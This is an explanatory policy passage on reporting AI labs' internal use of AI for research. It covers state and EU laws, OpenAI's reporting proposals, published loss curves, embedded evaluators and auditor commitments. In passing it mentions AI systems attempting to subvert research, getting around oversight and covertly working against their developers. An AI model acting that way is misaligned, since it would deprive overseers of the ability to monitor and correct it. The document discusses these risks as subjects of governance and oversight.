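Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. The metrics they suggest for this are the distribution of compute, the capital share, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Compute figures would show rivals how productively a lab does research, and a record of decisions could reveal its strategy. Reports of subversion could expose security weaknesses and damage confidence in the lab's products. A government could use this information without passing it to competitors, although industry-wide totals for so few companies would reveal some of it. Labs could also share sensitive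 metrics with outside auditors.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all regulate developers of the most capable models. None of their main AI laws requires a lab to report how it divides its compute, how its researchers spend their time or how much AI speeds up their work.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, comes closest to addressing internal use. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Chan and colleagues point out that this framework must cover risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that models get around oversight. Developers must also regularly send a summary of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the public doesn't see that summary. A company can describe how it manages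 the dangers of its internal agents without disclosing how many it runs or how much they accelerate its research.

OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply. The document describes the company's procedures for assessing and reducing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's code of practice.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, requiring published frameworks and reports of safety incidents, but it imposes no duties until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, groups the act with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as laws with common requirements.

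The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training and give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, includes a form for this information. The Act counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as part of training, so the figure covers more than pre-training. But each figure is for a single model, so it doesn't show how much of a company's compute serves customers or runs agents for staff. The code also tells companies to consider whether a model can automate AI research when they look for serious risks, but that assessment doesn't measure how much faster the lab now works.

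| Law | Split of compute | Researchers' time | Acceleration | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | No, only risks from internal use | The company's framework |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | No | The company's framework |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No, only training compute for each model | No | No, only a model's ability to automate research | Summaries of risk procedures, but not the compute figure |

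*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay from February 2026, objects that frontier AI laws provide no way to check in advance that labs follow their own frameworks. The essay accepts that leaving the content of the frameworks to companies may be sensible, because nobody yet knows the best safeguards. But this makes checking more important, since the company's own plan is then the main standard. California can fine companies for false statements and protects whistleblowers, but both measures help mainly after someone has noticed a problem.

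### OpenAI's proposals and the loss curves

OpenAI wants public tracking of progress towards self-improving AI to be mandatory, and its policy proposals call for national legislation to include shared measures of that progress. Under its June blueprint for the United States, labs would publish reports on how they track their progress, redacted for security and trade secrets. They would also give measurements to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check them.

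Under this plan, the government would probably see more of the numbers than the public would. Assessors could check whether a lab had counted its experiments or agent hours correctly, but they would still need an agreed way to measure acceleration from those counts. OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable measure of progress towards self-improvement, and wants CAISI to develop one urgently.

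The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises the blueprint for presenting its obligations as a list when they form a sequence, with prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. The blueprint does propose to build up CAISI's staff, funding and expertise before giving it major new duties. But if the law required labs to report progress before methods for measuring it existed, each lab would choose its own method.

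OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish one measure, pretraining loss, without being legally required to. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's trend since GPT-3.5. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Anthropic's chief science officer responded in December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

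The curves are useful because labs rarely share such data, but outsiders can't tell from them why models improved, since loss falls both when a lab uses more compute and when it finds better methods. The curves also exclude gains from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. If the labs added the training compute for each point, outsiders could estimate how much less compute a given loss now requires. Chan and colleagues include such an efficiency measure among their 14 metrics.

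### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic offers some outsiders much more information than it publishes. In September 2026 it committed to embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk to staff. In October it began giving this access to a team from METR, which had already reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research.

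Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. The evaluators are supposed to see such information and share their evidence and conclusions about risk. With access to the right records, they could check the split of compute against cluster logs and the number of researchers against staff lists. They could also find out what Anthropic counts when it reports an eightfold rise in code, but they could still only estimate how much AI speeds up the company's work.

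The public may receive much less information than the evaluators do. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's November assessment had to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Traditional tests of finished models can't replace this access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and that they depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by developers and report the results publicly. The proposal concerns AI systems that covertly work against their developers, but the method would also suit claims about research. An evaluator could use logs to check a claim that agents used less than 10% of R&D compute last quarter, but it would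 be much harder to test a claim that AI hasn't doubled the pace of progress.

Apollo Research has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea succeeding. It nonetheless warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give the evaluators' findings little weight.

Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators. It also says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

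Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, and according to Apollo Research, other frontier AI companies have also promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will use embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that other measures to slow development must apply to the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement. To set such limits, legislators would need an agreed measure of speed, which they don't have.

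### Auditors by the end of the year

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors. They signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

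An auditor could verify that the safety team exists and that the company follows its own standards. If those standards covered internal agents, the auditor could also check what the agents may do without human approval. None of the dated commitments mentions the division of compute, researchers' time or the pace of research, so an auditor will probably examine them only if the company includes them in the assignment.

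The quality of the audits will also depend on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from strict requirements, but the question is reasonable when companies hire their own auditors and the field has few common standards.

### Objections to more reporting

Cost is a weak objection for the largest labs. Chan and colleagues note that companies already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes. Even embedded evaluation, which involves far more than compiling figures, costs little compared with compute. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, or about $200 million a year, which is roughly 0.5% of its compute spending at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Time-tracking software and systems for detecting subversion would take more effort to build. The burden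 could be much heavier for small developers, and OpenAI's blueprint would require annual audits only of large ones.

Leaks are a more serious concern, because secrets could reach a rival through any outsider with access. Confidential reporting reduces the number of people who see the data but doesn't remove the risk. Some measures reveal less than others. The capital share, for instance, doesn't disclose how many chips a lab has, and Chan and colleagues consider it less sensitive than a full breakdown of compute.

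Publication could also do harm without revealing trade secrets. In the OpenAI discussion on LessWrong, an employee asked readers which of the company's graphs were harmful on balance to publish. A graph showing one lab accelerating might push others to hurry. But OpenAI argues in its blueprint that a lack of shared measurements could also intensify competition, presumably because companies would have to guess how far ahead their rivals are.

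Labs might also game the metrics, especially if a regulator attached a limit to one of them. A lab could reduce its reported internal inference by labelling agents' work as evaluation or synthetic data. This is a reason to use several metrics together, as Chan and colleagues recommend. The relabelling wouldn't change the capital share, for example, because it only moves costs between types of R&D compute. If the lab instead counted its agents' work as external inference, an auditor could compare the reported external total with customers' bills and free users' logs.

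Differences between companies' categories can mislead readers even when no company manipulates its figures. The share of chips that the invented 100-chip lab used for inference, for example, depended on the definition. Chan and colleagues suggest standard protocols and propose that labs hire outside organisations to collect some of the data. Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which OpenAI has already used, could provide common categories for staff and agents, though not for chips. Until labs agree on definitions, comparing a lab with its own past is safer than comparing it with a rival. A lab that changes its categories could publish figures under both the old and new definitions for one quarter, so readers can connect the two series.
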